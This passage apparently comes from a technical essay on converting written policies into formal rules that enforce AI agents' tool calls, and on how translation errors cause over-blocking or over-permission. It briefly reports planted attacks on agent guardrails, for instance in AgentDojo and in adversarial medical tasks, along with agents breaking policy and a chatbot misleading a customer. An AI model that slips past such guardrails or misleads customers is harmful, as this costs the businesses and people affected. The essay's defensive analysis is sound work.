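- First code: deny a refund above $500 unless a supervisor has approved some charge within 30 minutes.
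- English made from the code: a refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval of a charge within the previous 30 minutes.
- Second code: the same as the first.

The two versions match because the second and third translations were accurate. Whenever those two translations preserve meaning, the check passes, even if the first was wrong. A mismatch therefore means that the second or third translation was wrong, although the first may be wrong too.

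The check can still be useful, because rules that are hard to translate in one direction tend to be hard in the other. In a small blind test, one of the researchers read 25 of Claude's translations without knowing the solver's verdicts. One of the 14 that had passed contained a minor error, compared with three of the 11 that had failed. This is weak evidence that translations that pass are more likely to be correct. The other eight failures were false alarms.

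Amrollahi and colleagues then had a model identify the faulty step and repair it. With GPT-5.2 translating and Claude diagnosing, the match rate rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. However, the repairs aim to make the two versions of a rule agree, and two versions can agree while both are wrong. The English generated from the code may be more useful than the solver's result. A bank manager who reads "approval of a charge" next to "approval of that same charge" has a good chance of noticing the difference.

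### Several translations of the same sentence

A company can also have several models translate the same sentence and accept the result only if they agree. Amazon does this in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. The service doesn't control tool calls, but it also has to turn English into logic. First, a model translates the policy document, and people can correct the translation. Then, for each answer, three models translate the chatbot's claims, and a solver tests whether the translations agree and whether the claims follow from the policy.

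Bayless, Buliani and colleagues reported in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025) that their method "exceeds 99% soundness". A later version of the work, by An, Bayless and colleagues, defines soundness as one minus the fraction of all decisions that were wrong approvals. The denominator includes answers the service didn't approve, so a service that never approved anything would score 100%.

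Their main test used 563 questions and answers about conditions in public documents, each run three times, for 1,689 decisions.

| Result | One translation | Three translations that agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | 317 | 169 |
| Wrong answers approved, out of 558 | 27 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| Share of correct answers approved | 28.0% | 14.9% |

With three translations, the service approved only 179 answers, 5.6% of which were wrong. The other 1,510 answers (89% of the total) received other verdicts, such as that the answer contradicts the policy, that it depends on missing facts, or that the translations disagree. Requiring the translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones.

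An and colleagues argue that this trade-off suits regulated industries, where a wrong approval is worse than a referral to staff. That may be true for a chatbot, but a policy engine that referred 85% of legitimate refunds to staff would be close to useless. A bank that translates a policy only once, however, can have a person review every disagreement.

### When translators share mistakes

Agreement is strong evidence only if the translators tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three translators each misread 100 out of 1,000 sentences. If their errors are independent, all three misread the same sentence only once in 1,000 on average (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose 50 of the sentences have misleading wording that all three misread in the same way, and each translator independently misreads another 50 of the remaining 950. All three then misread about 50 of the same sentences.

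| Outcome for 1,000 sentences | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three are right | 729 | 808 |
| All three agree on a wrong reading | At most 1 | 50 |
| They disagree, or share no single reading | About 270 | 142 |
| Share of agreed readings that are wrong | At most 0.1% | 5.8% |

The individual translators are equally accurate in both columns, but their agreement is far less reliable in the second. Agreement is also more common there, at 858 sentences against about 730, so a high rate of agreement may be a sign of shared errors. Adding translators wouldn't help with the 50 misleading sentences and would only reduce the number of other sentences on which everyone agrees.

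Amazon's results look more like the second column. With one translation, the service approved 27 of 558 wrong answers, or 4.8%. If three translations had each gone wrong independently at that rate, all three would have done so on about 0.01% of the wrong answers, or less than a tenth of one answer, but they did so on ten. Part of the difference probably comes from the policy document, which a model had translated and nobody had corrected. All three translations of an answer use the same translated policy, so an error in it affects them all.

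In *Safe Autoformalization*, Acar and Goldweber (2026) tested voting more directly, on security properties of AWS systems. They generated several formal versions of each property, grouped the equivalent ones, and took the largest group. Experts judged the results for 20 properties. For five, the winning version was too weak and would have accepted a configuration that violates the property.

In their alternative, a solver first orders the candidates from strict to permissive. For the property "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", the strictest candidates require certificates from both sides of the connection plus a further check, such as a signed token. A more permissive one requires only the certificates, and the most permissive accepts any valid credential, including an API key. The search starts from a strict candidate that satisfies the property. Before each move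 to a more permissive candidate, a model judges whether the extra cases it allows still satisfy the property, and the search stops the first time they don't. A second search starts from the permissive end and finds the strongest claim that the property definitely supports.

The cases between the two results remain ambiguous, and the author can be asked about them. Here, the question might be whether an API key counts as authentication when the client has no certificate. Such a question is more helpful than a low confidence score, which wouldn't show what the author needs to clarify.

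For the 20 properties, the search never chose a version that was too weak. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, without the ordering, it chose one that was too weak in five cases and rejected every candidate in six. The search can still fail because it relies on the model's answer at each step. In a further 152 properties, Acar and Goldweber confirmed three selections that were too weak, but they inspected only the cases that another model had flagged. Their measure of safety also doesn't penalize overblocking, so a version that is much too strict counts as safe.

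Some disagreements between translations have no right answer. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that compares several models' translations of English into a logic for describing sequences of events, then uses the differences to guide the models towards one formula. Before testing it, the researchers checked existing benchmarks for ambiguity and inconsistency and removed 48.43% of the data. A translator that matched the reference answer for one of the removed sentences might only have made the same arbitrary choice as the person who wrote the answer.

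### A separate model for the tests

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy left separating test writing from code writing for future work. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 228 software projects on GitHub. One model writes an access policy from the project's code, comments and documentation, and a different model writes test requests with expected decisions from the same material. Neither model has to reproduce the developers' existing policy. Those policies would be a poor reference because between 41% and 56% of them, depending on the policy language, failed that language's validator.

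The project's code can settle questions that the prose leaves open. In one bookstore application, the documentation says that publishers can view their own books but doesn't define "own". The program defines it by setting each book's owner to the publisher's username. According to a comment elsewhere, a publisher named Dante also has access to a book that belongs to William, an exception missing from the documented rule.

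The policies matched the tests in 98.2% to 99.6% of cases for OpenFGA, a language based on relationships between users and objects, compared with 82.0% to 86.5% for Cedar and 76.3% to 80.2% for Rego. Mostofa and colleagues reviewed 390 of the tests by hand and found 91.5% to 96.9% of them correct, so faulty tests can explain only part of the mismatches in Cedar and Rego.

The OpenFGA result suggests the opposite problem, that some policies agreed with faulty tests. At least 3.1% of the sampled tests were faulty, but the policies disagreed with at most 1.8% of the OpenFGA tests, so some must have agreed with faulty ones unless the sample was unrepresentative. Mostofa and colleagues warn of this, because the two models work from the same evidence and their errors may be correlated. Using different models removes one source of shared error, but a misleading comment can still mislead both.

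### Whether people notice mistakes

All of these methods eventually depend on a person reading something and deciding whether it is right. *AutoCedar* cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which fewer than half of developers said they always check AI-generated code before it ships. People who do check a policy may still misread it.

Vatsa and colleagues tested this with 41 software engineers and graduate students who had moderate experience with AWS. The policy in the first task contained several narrow rules and one broad rule that opened every storage folder. Working from the raw policy text, 25 participants (61%) correctly listed everything the policy allowed. The other 16 missed the full extent of the access that the broad rule granted.

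In the second task, participants saw two policies that looked different but allowed the same requests. Only 18 participants (44%) recognised that the new version added no access, and 16 (39%) recognised that it removed none. Bank reviewers who see changes that don't exist might reject a correct policy, or "fix" it and introduce an error.

The participants then repeated the tasks with a tool that summarises what a policy allows. It calculates the exact set of permitted resources and has a language model simplify the description. If the simplified version differs too much from the exact one, the tool shows the exact one. With the tool, all 41 participants listed the full scope, 39 saw that the new policy added nothing, and 38 saw that it removed nothing. Everyone used the raw text first, so some of the improvement may come from practice, but probably not most of it. The study covered only two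 scenarios, and it tested whether people understand a policy, which is easier than judging whether it matches an English document.

*AutoCedar* includes a study closer to that second question. Fourteen people saw a requirement, a request and extracts from two anonymous policies, and judged which policy handled the request better. They preferred the full system's policy in 82 of 98 answers and the directly generated one in eight; the other eight answers were a tie or neither. They could evidently tell a more precise policy from a vaguer one when they saw both. A reviewer at a bank usually has only one, and the study didn't test whether people would catch a faulty condition like the producer's before approving it.

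An and colleagues measured the effect of careful review in one case, a translation of Ryanair's refund policy. On 62 test statements, the uncorrected translation wrongly approved two and approved 25% of the correct ones. After a person revised it with the system's help, it made no wrong approvals and approved 45.5% of the correct statements. The numbers are small, and the reviser had used some of the tests while making corrections, though about a third were new.

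The revision took several hours, and much of the work was deciding what the airline meant. The policy offers a refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't specify whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can still claim, and only the airline could answer that. The policy also denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then makes exceptions in a later section. The translation didn't include this override, so its rules contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding. The system could identify the two conflicting rules, and a careful reader could then correct them using the policy document.

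## How rules change meaning in translation

Much of the work on Ryanair's policy went into questions that the document had left open. A translator answers such questions even without noticing them, and the same few recur across policies. AWS warns policy writers about four: whether a rule concerns an attempt or a completed act, what period it covers, whose actions it counts, and which side of a threshold the boundary case falls on. Translators also combine conditions incorrectly, by turning an exception into a condition that applies to every case or by requiring one of several alternatives in every case. A compiler accepts these mistakes, as well as any answer to the open questions, right or wrong.

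### Which way a misreading errs

The same misreading can make a policy block too much or allow too much, depending on where it occurs. Suppose it makes a condition harder to meet. If the condition is in a permit, the policy overblocks because fewer requests qualify. In a prohibition, the same change allows too much because the rule stops fewer requests. If the condition is in a prohibition's "unless" clause, the policy overblocks because fewer requests are exempt. The table applies this to rules for the bank's agent, some of which are invented.

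| Misreading | What the code does | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempt taken for a completed act, in a prerequisite | Allows a transfer after an identity check that the caller failed | Over-permission |
| Attempt taken for a completed act, in a cap | Counts blocked transfers towards the cap | Overblocking |
| Window too long, in an approval rule | Accepts yesterday's approval as "recent" | Over-permission |
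| Window too long, in a cap | Adds up a whole day's transfers for an hourly cap | Overblocking |
| Wrong subject of a count | Applies to each account a limit meant for each caller | Either |
| "More than" becomes "at least" | Requires approval for a refund of exactly $500 | Overblocking |
| Exception becomes a condition | Requires a supervisor's approval for every refund, including those under $500 | Overblocking |
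| Alternative becomes a requirement, in a permit | Demands a passcode and a security answer where either should do | Overblocking |
| Alternative becomes a requirement, in a prohibition | Blocks a refund only if the charge is both too old and already refunded, where either should be enough | Over-permission |

When a rule sets a numerical limit without saying what the limit applies to, neither reading is the safer choice, because each allows something the other forbids. AWS's example is "No more than three transfers per hour", which could mean three by each caller or three against each account. A per-account limit lets a caller with four accounts make twelve transfers an hour, while a per-caller limit lets two people who share an account make six from it.

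Even when a rule gives the length of a window, it may not say when the window starts. A daily limit might restart at midnight or cover the previous 24 hours. If it restarts at midnight, a customer with a $50,000 limit could move that much at 11:50 pm and again at 12:10 am. Dogwood's windows always end at the current call, so they would block the second transfer. They also keep each calendar day's total within the limit, because the check on the day's last transfer counts all the earlier ones. If the bank meant a restart at midnight, the code blocks some transfers the bank wanted to allow, and AWS notes that a restart needs a different control.

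A threshold's effect depends on what the count includes as well as on the comparison sign. AWS publishes a rule that limits refund attempts to three per account per hour, and its code denies a call when the count is greater than three. The count includes the call being decided, so a fourth attempt brings it to four and is denied. If a translator changed the rule to count completed refunds but kept the same comparison, the fourth refund would not yet be included. The count would be three, and the code would allow the call.

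### A cap that one mistake can use up

AWS's code for the bank's $50,000 cap on transfers counts every attempt, which AWS calls "the safer reading for a cap". The code denies a transfer request if the total of all attempts in the previous 12 hours, including the current one, exceeds $50,000. Under this rule, a single mistaken request for more than $50,000 would be denied but still counted, so every other transfer would be denied for the next 12 hours. AWS doesn't discuss this case.

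Suppose a customer asks to move $600, and the agent enters 60000 because it assumes the tool counts in cents. The engine correctly denies the $60,000 transfer. But AWS says that denied attempts still count toward the similar limit on refunds, so the engine's history must record a denied call as both a request and an error. The $60,000 therefore stays in the total even though no money has moved.

| Time | Attempted transfer | Total of attempts in the past 12 hours | Coded rule | If only completed transfers and the current one counted |
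| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 am | $60,000 | $60,000 | Deny | Deny |
| 9:02 am | $600 | $60,600 | Deny | Allow |
| 11:00 am | $10 | $60,610 | Deny | Allow |
| 8:59 pm | $10 | $60,620 | Deny | Allow |
| 9:01 pm | $10 | $630 | Allow | Allow |

The mistaken attempt alone exceeds the cap, so the code denies every further transfer for 12 hours. No other rule can make an exception, because in AWS's policy languages a matching prohibition overrides all permits. Retrying can also prolong the block. An agent that retried the $600 transfer every five minutes would never succeed, because its attempts over 12 hours would total more than $86,000.

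The customer can escape the block by starting a new session, since each session has its own count. A determined caller would do that, so the block mostly affects honest customers.

Counting attempts can weaken the limit on money leaving the account. The schema declares the amount as a whole number, which can be negative. An attempted transfer of minus $1 million would lower the total by $1 million for 12 hours, even if the transfer tool rejected it. The cap would then allow a real transfer of $60,000. A separate rule against negative amounts wouldn't help, because the denied attempt would still count toward the total. The bank would have to leave negative amounts out of the sum or have the gateway reject them before the engine records them.

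Counting only completed transfers can let customers exceed the limit. If a translator only changed AWS's code to add up completed transfers, the total would no longer include the current request, and a customer who had moved $40,000 could move another $30,000. Even with that corrected, several transfers sent at the same moment could all pass before any was complete, as in InfoQ's example of the $5,000 cap. The bank probably wants a third version, which counts a transfer as soon as the engine allows it and removes it from the total if it fails. The sentence in the bank's document fits all three versions.

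The code also determines whose transfers count by adding up every transfer in the session, regardless of which account the money comes from. The refund limit, by contrast, applies to each account separately.

### Ten translations of one airline policy

In a trial, Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate the airline policy from τ²-Bench into Datalog for their engine, FORGE. The translation turned an alternative into a requirement, despite several layers of checking.

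Their pipeline first splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every Datalog rule must name the requirement it came from, so the pipeline can find requirements without a rule and rules without a requirement. A model then describes each rule in English without seeing the original sentence, and the pipeline compares the description with the requirement. Hiding the sentence keeps the model from reading the intended meaning into an unclear rule. The pipeline also uses recordings of the agent at work to check assumptions about the system, such as which messages come from the customer, because a rule that looks for the wrong label never matches and produces no error.

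The final check compares the engine's verdicts with those of a judge, which is also a language model. The agent works through practice tasks while the engine blocks nothing. Whenever the engine would have to decide on a call, the judge reads the English policy and the conversation so far and labels the call as allowed or not. The pipeline revises the Datalog until its verdicts match the judge's labels, except where a review finds a label mistaken.

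Palumbo and colleagues ran the pipeline five times on ten practice tasks, with new translations, recordings and labels each time. They then enforced each finished policy on three other tasks, with five runs per task, and did the same with a policy they had written by hand.

| Policy | Task 8 | Task 43 | Task 47 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation 1 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.933 |
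| Translation 2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 3 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| Translation 4 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.867 |
| Translation 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.667 |
| Handwritten | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |

The five translations had an average success rate of 0.893 on the new tasks, and another five, from an earlier version of the pipeline, averaged 0.853. All ten had agreed with the judge on every recorded decision, yet their individual success rates on the new tasks ranged from 0.533 to 1.000, and only three succeeded in every run.

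Seven of the eight failures in the table were blocked cancellations in Task 43. The airline lets a customer cancel if any one of these is true:

- the ticket is in business class
- the customer booked within the last 24 hours
- the airline cancelled the flight
- the customer has travel insurance and is cancelling because of health or weather

A covered reason, meaning health or weather, matters only for the insurance route. Write B, D and C for the first three conditions, I for insurance and R for a covered reason. The airline's rule is

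B or D or C or (I and R)

The faulty translations required a covered reason for every cancellation:

R and (B or D or C or I)

Any cancellation that meets the second formula also meets the first, so this mistake can only overblock. For example, it stops a business-class passenger who booked by accident from cancelling, although the airline's policy allows it.

Some translations also required the customer's most recent message to confirm the cancellation. If a customer said yes and then asked how long the refund would take, these translations might refuse the cancellation until the customer said yes again. The handwritten policy avoids this unnecessary refusal by accepting a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation. But it doesn't tie the confirmation to a particular booking, so a "yes" about one booking could count for another.

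A content predicate made the error worse. Both the translated and the handwritten policies used one to identify the customer's reason, and in both it failed to match the wording in Task 43. This did no harm in the handwritten policy, because the customer could qualify by another route, but every route in the faulty translations depended on the predicate.

### Why the recordings could not reveal the error

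The judge labelled all three attempted cancellations in the recordings as violations. In one, the agent hadn't verified that the customer was eligible, and in the other two it hadn't obtained confirmation. A policy that denied every cancellation would have matched all three labels, so the recordings contained no counterexample that could have led the pipeline to revise the faulty rule.

Yu and colleagues caught their reversed telecoms rule because their recordings contained 49 payment requests that the agent had correctly sent. To catch the error in the airline's rule, the pipeline needed at least one proper cancellation without a covered reason. Recordings of an agent doing practice tasks include such cases only by chance, but a tester can produce them deliberately by writing one request for each alternative in a rule that meets only that alternative. The airline's rule would need four such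 requests, and the business-class one alone would have exposed the error.

The other checks also missed the mistake. Matching rules to requirements couldn't help much, since the policy does mention covered reasons. Comparing the English description of the faulty rule with the original should have revealed a difference, but evidently didn't. Splitting the policy into single conditions may have contributed to the mistake, because the "or" that joins the alternatives doesn't belong to any one of them.

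The same model was both judge and translator, but Palumbo and colleagues don't attribute this defect to a shared misreading. An independent human judge would presumably have labelled the same three cancellations as violations, and the faulty rule would still have passed.

The trial is small, with one policy and three test tasks, and most of the failures come from a single defect. Its success rates are better at detecting overblocking than over-permission, because the benchmark mainly grades the outcome of a task, not whether the agent followed every rule along the way. Palumbo and colleagues ran the same benchmark's retail tasks without enforcement and found 17 runs in which the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids. Thirteen of those runs received full marks. The two translations with perfect scores in the table could therefore still allow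 actions that the airline prohibits.

### Fifty-two programmers and a speed limit

People also change rules when they code them. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote a program to enforce speed limits. The programmers had sensor readings of a car's speed over an hour-long commute and data on the speed limits along the route. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets for this drive to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit.

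The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Some of its programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since officers usually tolerate speeds 5 to 10 miles per hour above the limit. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes the variation in results to assumptions such as whether to ticket every violation, following the letter of the law, or tolerate minor ones, following its intent.

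The programmers also had to decide what counts as one offence. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays above the limit for ten minutes, the program could issue one ticket or 600. A police officer with a speed gun never faces this choice, so the law did not need to settle it. The car also sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

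After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. According to Robohub, all said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself. The programmers evidently thought their programs were too harsh, even where the code followed the instructions.

The students had no legal training, and a police force would presumably have given them more guidance. Some groups did receive a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked. The researchers recommended such specifications, along with rigorous testing. They also warned against leaving outside contractors to code laws, because details that look technical may need a decision from someone with the authority to make rules.

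Two years later, the same four researchers argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) that coded enforcement requires people to make every decision about context in advance, while many laws assume that someone will show leniency afterwards. Programmers can code some leniency, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow. But somebody has to choose the number, and it applies equally to a distracted driver and to one making way for an ambulance.

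### Nine hundred incorrect rules in Colorado

The same problem has occurred in a working system. In September 2004, Colorado began using the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide who could receive Medicaid (public health insurance), food stamps and other aid. The law professor Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), found that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system by April 2007. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions in that time.

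The system wrongly denied some benefits and wrongly granted others. It denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that the law didn't authorise, and to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". It also gave food stamps to college students who didn't work the required 20 hours a week.

Some of these errors resemble the misreadings in AI translations. The cancer rule looks like the airline error, since it imposed a condition on people whose route to eligibility didn't require it. Another rule widened an exception. Under Colorado law, a drug conviction disqualifies someone from food stamps only if the court found that the person had misused the benefits, but the system cut off people with past drug problems anyway.

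Citron drew the 900 from release notes in which the system's staff recorded corrections. The figure leaves out errors nobody had found and doesn't measure what share of all the rules was wrong. Citron considers Colorado a worst case but warns that subtler distortions elsewhere might never be discovered. Over-permission is probably harder to find than overblocking, because a patient who loses coverage complains and a student who receives extra food stamps has no reason to.

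An error could remain in the system long after it was found. In May 2005 the Denver Post reported problems with the coverage of cancer patients, but programmers didn't fix the rule until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right results, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around the system's faults. In 2008 the state repaid the federal government $9.4 million because of errors in processing food stamps, according to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). Some of those errors may have been caseworkers' mistakes rather than faults in the code.

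Citron argues that programmers who distort a rule are in effect making new policy without the authority or expertise. The difficulty of coding can also influence which policies are adopted. In Massachusetts, technology specialists talked officials out of benefit rules that would have been hard and expensive to automate. Rules dropped this way never show up as translation errors because nobody writes them down.

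### What changes when a model does the coding

Most of these misreadings could occur whether a person or a model coded the rule. A speed limit doesn't define what counts as one offence, and the bank's cap doesn't define "transferred", so either would have to choose a meaning. AWS says that clear policies reduce errors whether a person or an agent follows them. People and models are also both inconsistent when they code rules. The 52 programmers disagreed about one speed limit, and the ten airline translations performed very differently although they came from the same text.

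There is little evidence on whether programmers or models misread rules more often. In the airline trial, the handwritten policy succeeded in every run and most of the translations didn't. But that was one policy, written by the people who built the engine, who probably took more care than an ordinary programmer would. The speed-limit experiment compared programs only with one another, and Colorado's count doesn't include the total needed to calculate a rate. None of these figures gives an error rate for programmers that can be compared with a model's.

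Using a model does make it cheaper to repeat the translation. Colorado could hardly have hired ten teams to code its benefit rules separately, but a bank can have a model translate its policy ten times and look for requests on which the versions give different results. The bank could then ask the policy's author about those requests. In the airline trial, a business-class cancellation without a covered reason would have separated the faulty translations from those that coded the alternatives correctly.

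The ten versions could still share a mistake, probably more easily than versions written by ten programmers, because each programmer would read the document with different experience, while runs of the same model differ only in their random sampling.

A model could rewrite the Colorado cancer rule in minutes, so a correction wouldn't have to take two years. Someone would still have to notice the error and know what the law required. The West Point students noticed something was wrong when they imagined driving under their own programs. A bank can do something similar by showing whoever wrote the transfer cap how it affects an ordinary customer, such as one who can't move $10 because the agent mistyped an earlier amount.

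## What a policy engine can see when an agent acts

Even if the bank's policy code matches its author's intent exactly, it can give wrong results once the agent is working, because the engine checks only the calls that reach it and has only the facts it receives. Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that FORGE, their Datalog engine, will never let a prohibited action run, provided two conditions hold. Complete mediation means that every action the policy covers passes through the engine before it takes effect. Faithful observation means that the facts supplied to the engine correctly describe the events, people and earlier steps the policy refers to. Both depend on the software around the engine, which a proof about the policy doesn't cover.

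### Actions that never reach the engine

The refund rule applies to calls to the refund tool. If another team connects a second payment tool directly to the agent, the agent can pay out money without the engine evaluating the payment.

The engine may also fail to return a decision. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a product in which each agent role has a setting for this case. The software refuses the call if the setting is "closed", and lets it run and writes a note to a local log if the setting is "open_with_alert". The product ships with "open_with_alert" as the default, although its documentation recommends "closed" for every role whose policy is meant to be enforced. A bank that kept the default would stop enforcing its refund limit whenever the engine went down.

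Some harmful acts involve no tool call. If the agent tells a customer that a $900 refund has been approved, the engine has nothing to check. Yu and colleagues' system does not cover rules about what an agent may say. Such statements can cost a company money, and Hong and colleagues cite Air Canada, which had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled. The bank could make the agent send every message through a tool, but the policy would then need a content predicate to judge the text.

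### Facts that never arrive

A missing fact can make a policy too lenient or too strict, depending on how the rule uses it. If nobody records which accounts are frozen, a rule that forbids transfers from frozen accounts never applies, while a rule that permits transfers only for verified callers blocks every transfer if nobody records the verification. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes a policy language in which a required condition fails if its field is missing, but a prohibition doesn't match. Yu and colleagues' compiler therefore codes confirmations and authorisations as requirements where possible, so that a missing fact blocks the call.

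The medical policy that Mondl and colleagues generated at Sondera has one rule of each kind, and both read the same fact. Simplified, they are:

```
Rule 2.4: forbid a write when session facts exist and "confirmed" is false
Rule 5.1: forbid a write unless session facts exist and "confirmed" is true
```

When the session facts are present, the two rules block the same calls. If the software that supplies those facts isn't running, rule 2.4 blocks nothing and rule 5.1 blocks every write to a patient's record.

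Neither failure produces an error message. Staff will soon notice that no write succeeds, but a prohibition that never applies looks just like one the agent never breaks. The tools may not reveal the problem either. In the airline tasks studied in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of the observed failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool raising an error.

A rule can also check for a fact under the wrong field name. One of Yu and colleagues' prohibitions read a "recipient" field that the tools it guarded didn't have, so it never applied, and 15 of 105 planted attacks in that part of the AgentDojo benchmark ran. Their compiler can replace such a condition with a broader one that reads a field the tools do have. This change stopped all the attacks but cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

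Facts are often missing because the people who built the tools didn't expect a policy to use them. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a deployment in regulated finance in which tool calls carried no case number, session details or record of origin, so the team had to change every tool's interface. Hong and colleagues added arguments to 6 of 16 airline tools and 6 of 8 medical tools. For example, the airline's cancellation tool originally took only a ticket number, but their version also takes a user's identifier, which the software compares with the ticket's owner. However, the model fills in that argument, so an agent that looked up and entered the owner's identifier would pass the check no matter who was asking. Taking the identifier from the customer's login would be safer.

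Missing links between events cause a similar problem in FORGE, because they leave the policy blind to part of what influenced an action.

### A threshold in the wrong unit

The refund rule requires approval when "amount > 500". If the refund tool sends amounts in cents, a refund of $5.01 arrives as 501 and needs a supervisor's approval. If the rule is written in cents and the tool sends dollars, refunds over $500 can go through without approval.

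| Condition in the rule | Tool sends | Smallest refund that needs approval | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| amount > 500 | Whole dollars | $501 | |
| amount > 500 | Cents | $5.01 | Overblocking |
| amount > 50000 | Cents | $500.01 | |
| amount > 50000 | Whole dollars | $50,001 | Over-permission |

The last row is the most dangerous because most customers would never notice it. The effects are reversed in a permit rule. For example, the bank's other rule permits refunds of up to 2500, which would mean $25 if the tool counted in cents.

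A validator can't catch any of these errors. It can catch a renamed field, but only if someone rebuilds the schema and checks the policy again. The bank could therefore put the unit in the field's name, so that the old policy would fail validation if "amountDollars" became "amountCents". The bank could also use a test copy of the tool to try refunds of $400 and $600, both without approval. The correct policy allows the first and denies the second, and a policy with either of the unit errors in the table gets one of them wrong.

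### How often tools change

Tools can change after someone has approved them. In August 2026, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which servers use to offer tools. Of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host under the same name.

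*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed the registry for 89 days, found much less change. According to *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), only 8.6% of the 19,099 servers had their descriptions rewritten, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes. This result is closer to Kraishan's than it looks, because Kraishan counted changes over as much as eleven months and only among servers with several versions. The 3,242 servers with rewritten descriptions in Kraishan's count make up 15% of the whole registry.

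These studies measured what servers advertise, and the registry doesn't record tool definitions. A switch from dollars to cents wouldn't show up in the registry unless the developer also changed the description. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) demonstrated a similar problem with official software releases. After an update, a call can still fit the approved schema but run new code that sends data elsewhere or modifies something different. *ToolContractGate* (2026) proposes comparing every request with an approved, versioned contract. This catches outdated versions and missing fields, but not a tool whose behavior changes while its declaration stays the same.

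Some changes are at least easy to notice, such as a server that stops working. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. If a tool doesn't respond, the agent can't use it to take actions such as issuing a refund.

None of these studies counted how often a tool change caused a policy to give a wrong verdict, so the size of the problem is unknown. The registry figures also have little bearing on a bank that runs its own refund tool, because the bank can hold back each new version until the policy has passed its tests again.

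### Phrases that a pattern misses

Some facts come from patterns that search the conversation for particular words. Mondl and colleagues' medical policy forbids an urgent order unless the user has asked for urgency, and comments in the code list the words that count, such as "rush", "expedite", "right away" and "asap". If a doctor writes "she can't wait until tomorrow", the message would probably match none of them, and the engine would deny the urgent order the doctor wanted. "There's no rush" contains "rush", so it might lead the engine to allow an urgent order that nobody requested.

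A similar pattern tests whether the user has reviewed a patient's allergies before the agent prescribes a drug. It matches words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none", so "I haven't checked for allergies" could count as confirmation.

### The replay of medical records tasks

Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar policy by replaying recorded traces from Hong and colleagues' experiments with the medical-records benchmark MedAgentBench. The engine's denials therefore had no effect on what the agent did next.

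Hong and colleagues' policy for the benchmark has 88 rules. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 of them, and an automated hazard analysis supplied the other 38. The researchers judged 34 of the rules enforceable and coded 23 of those by hand. They did not code the other 11 because ten needed medical knowledge, such as which dosage units suit which drugs, and the benchmark already enforced one.

The replay covered 300 ordinary tasks and 50 adversarial ones (49 in one case), in which a user tries to make the agent break a rule. The agent worked with general web requests, a separate tool for each operation, or those separate tools plus Hong and colleagues' guardrails. The last column is the total number of traces minus those that tried to write.

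| Tasks | Tools | Broke Hong and colleagues' coded rules | Blocked by Cedar | Blocked, of traces that tried to write | Blocked, of traces that did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Web requests | 39.0% | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 | 2 of 211 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools | 23.0% | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 | 94 of 216 |
| Ordinary | Separate tools, guarded | 0.0% | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 | 82 of 214 |
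| Adversarial | Web requests | 78.0% | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 | 2 of 16 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools | 62.0% | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 | 8 of 17 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools, guarded | 0.0% | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 | 10 of 17 |

In the guarded sets, Cedar blocked 55.7% of the ordinary traces and 85.7% of the adversarial ones, even though the agent had broken none of the 23 hand-coded rules. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of wider coverage, saying the figures "measure violations of the rest of the policy". They consider the result even stronger for traces that include a write, where Cedar blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary ones, because they regard traces without a write as "unblockable by construction".

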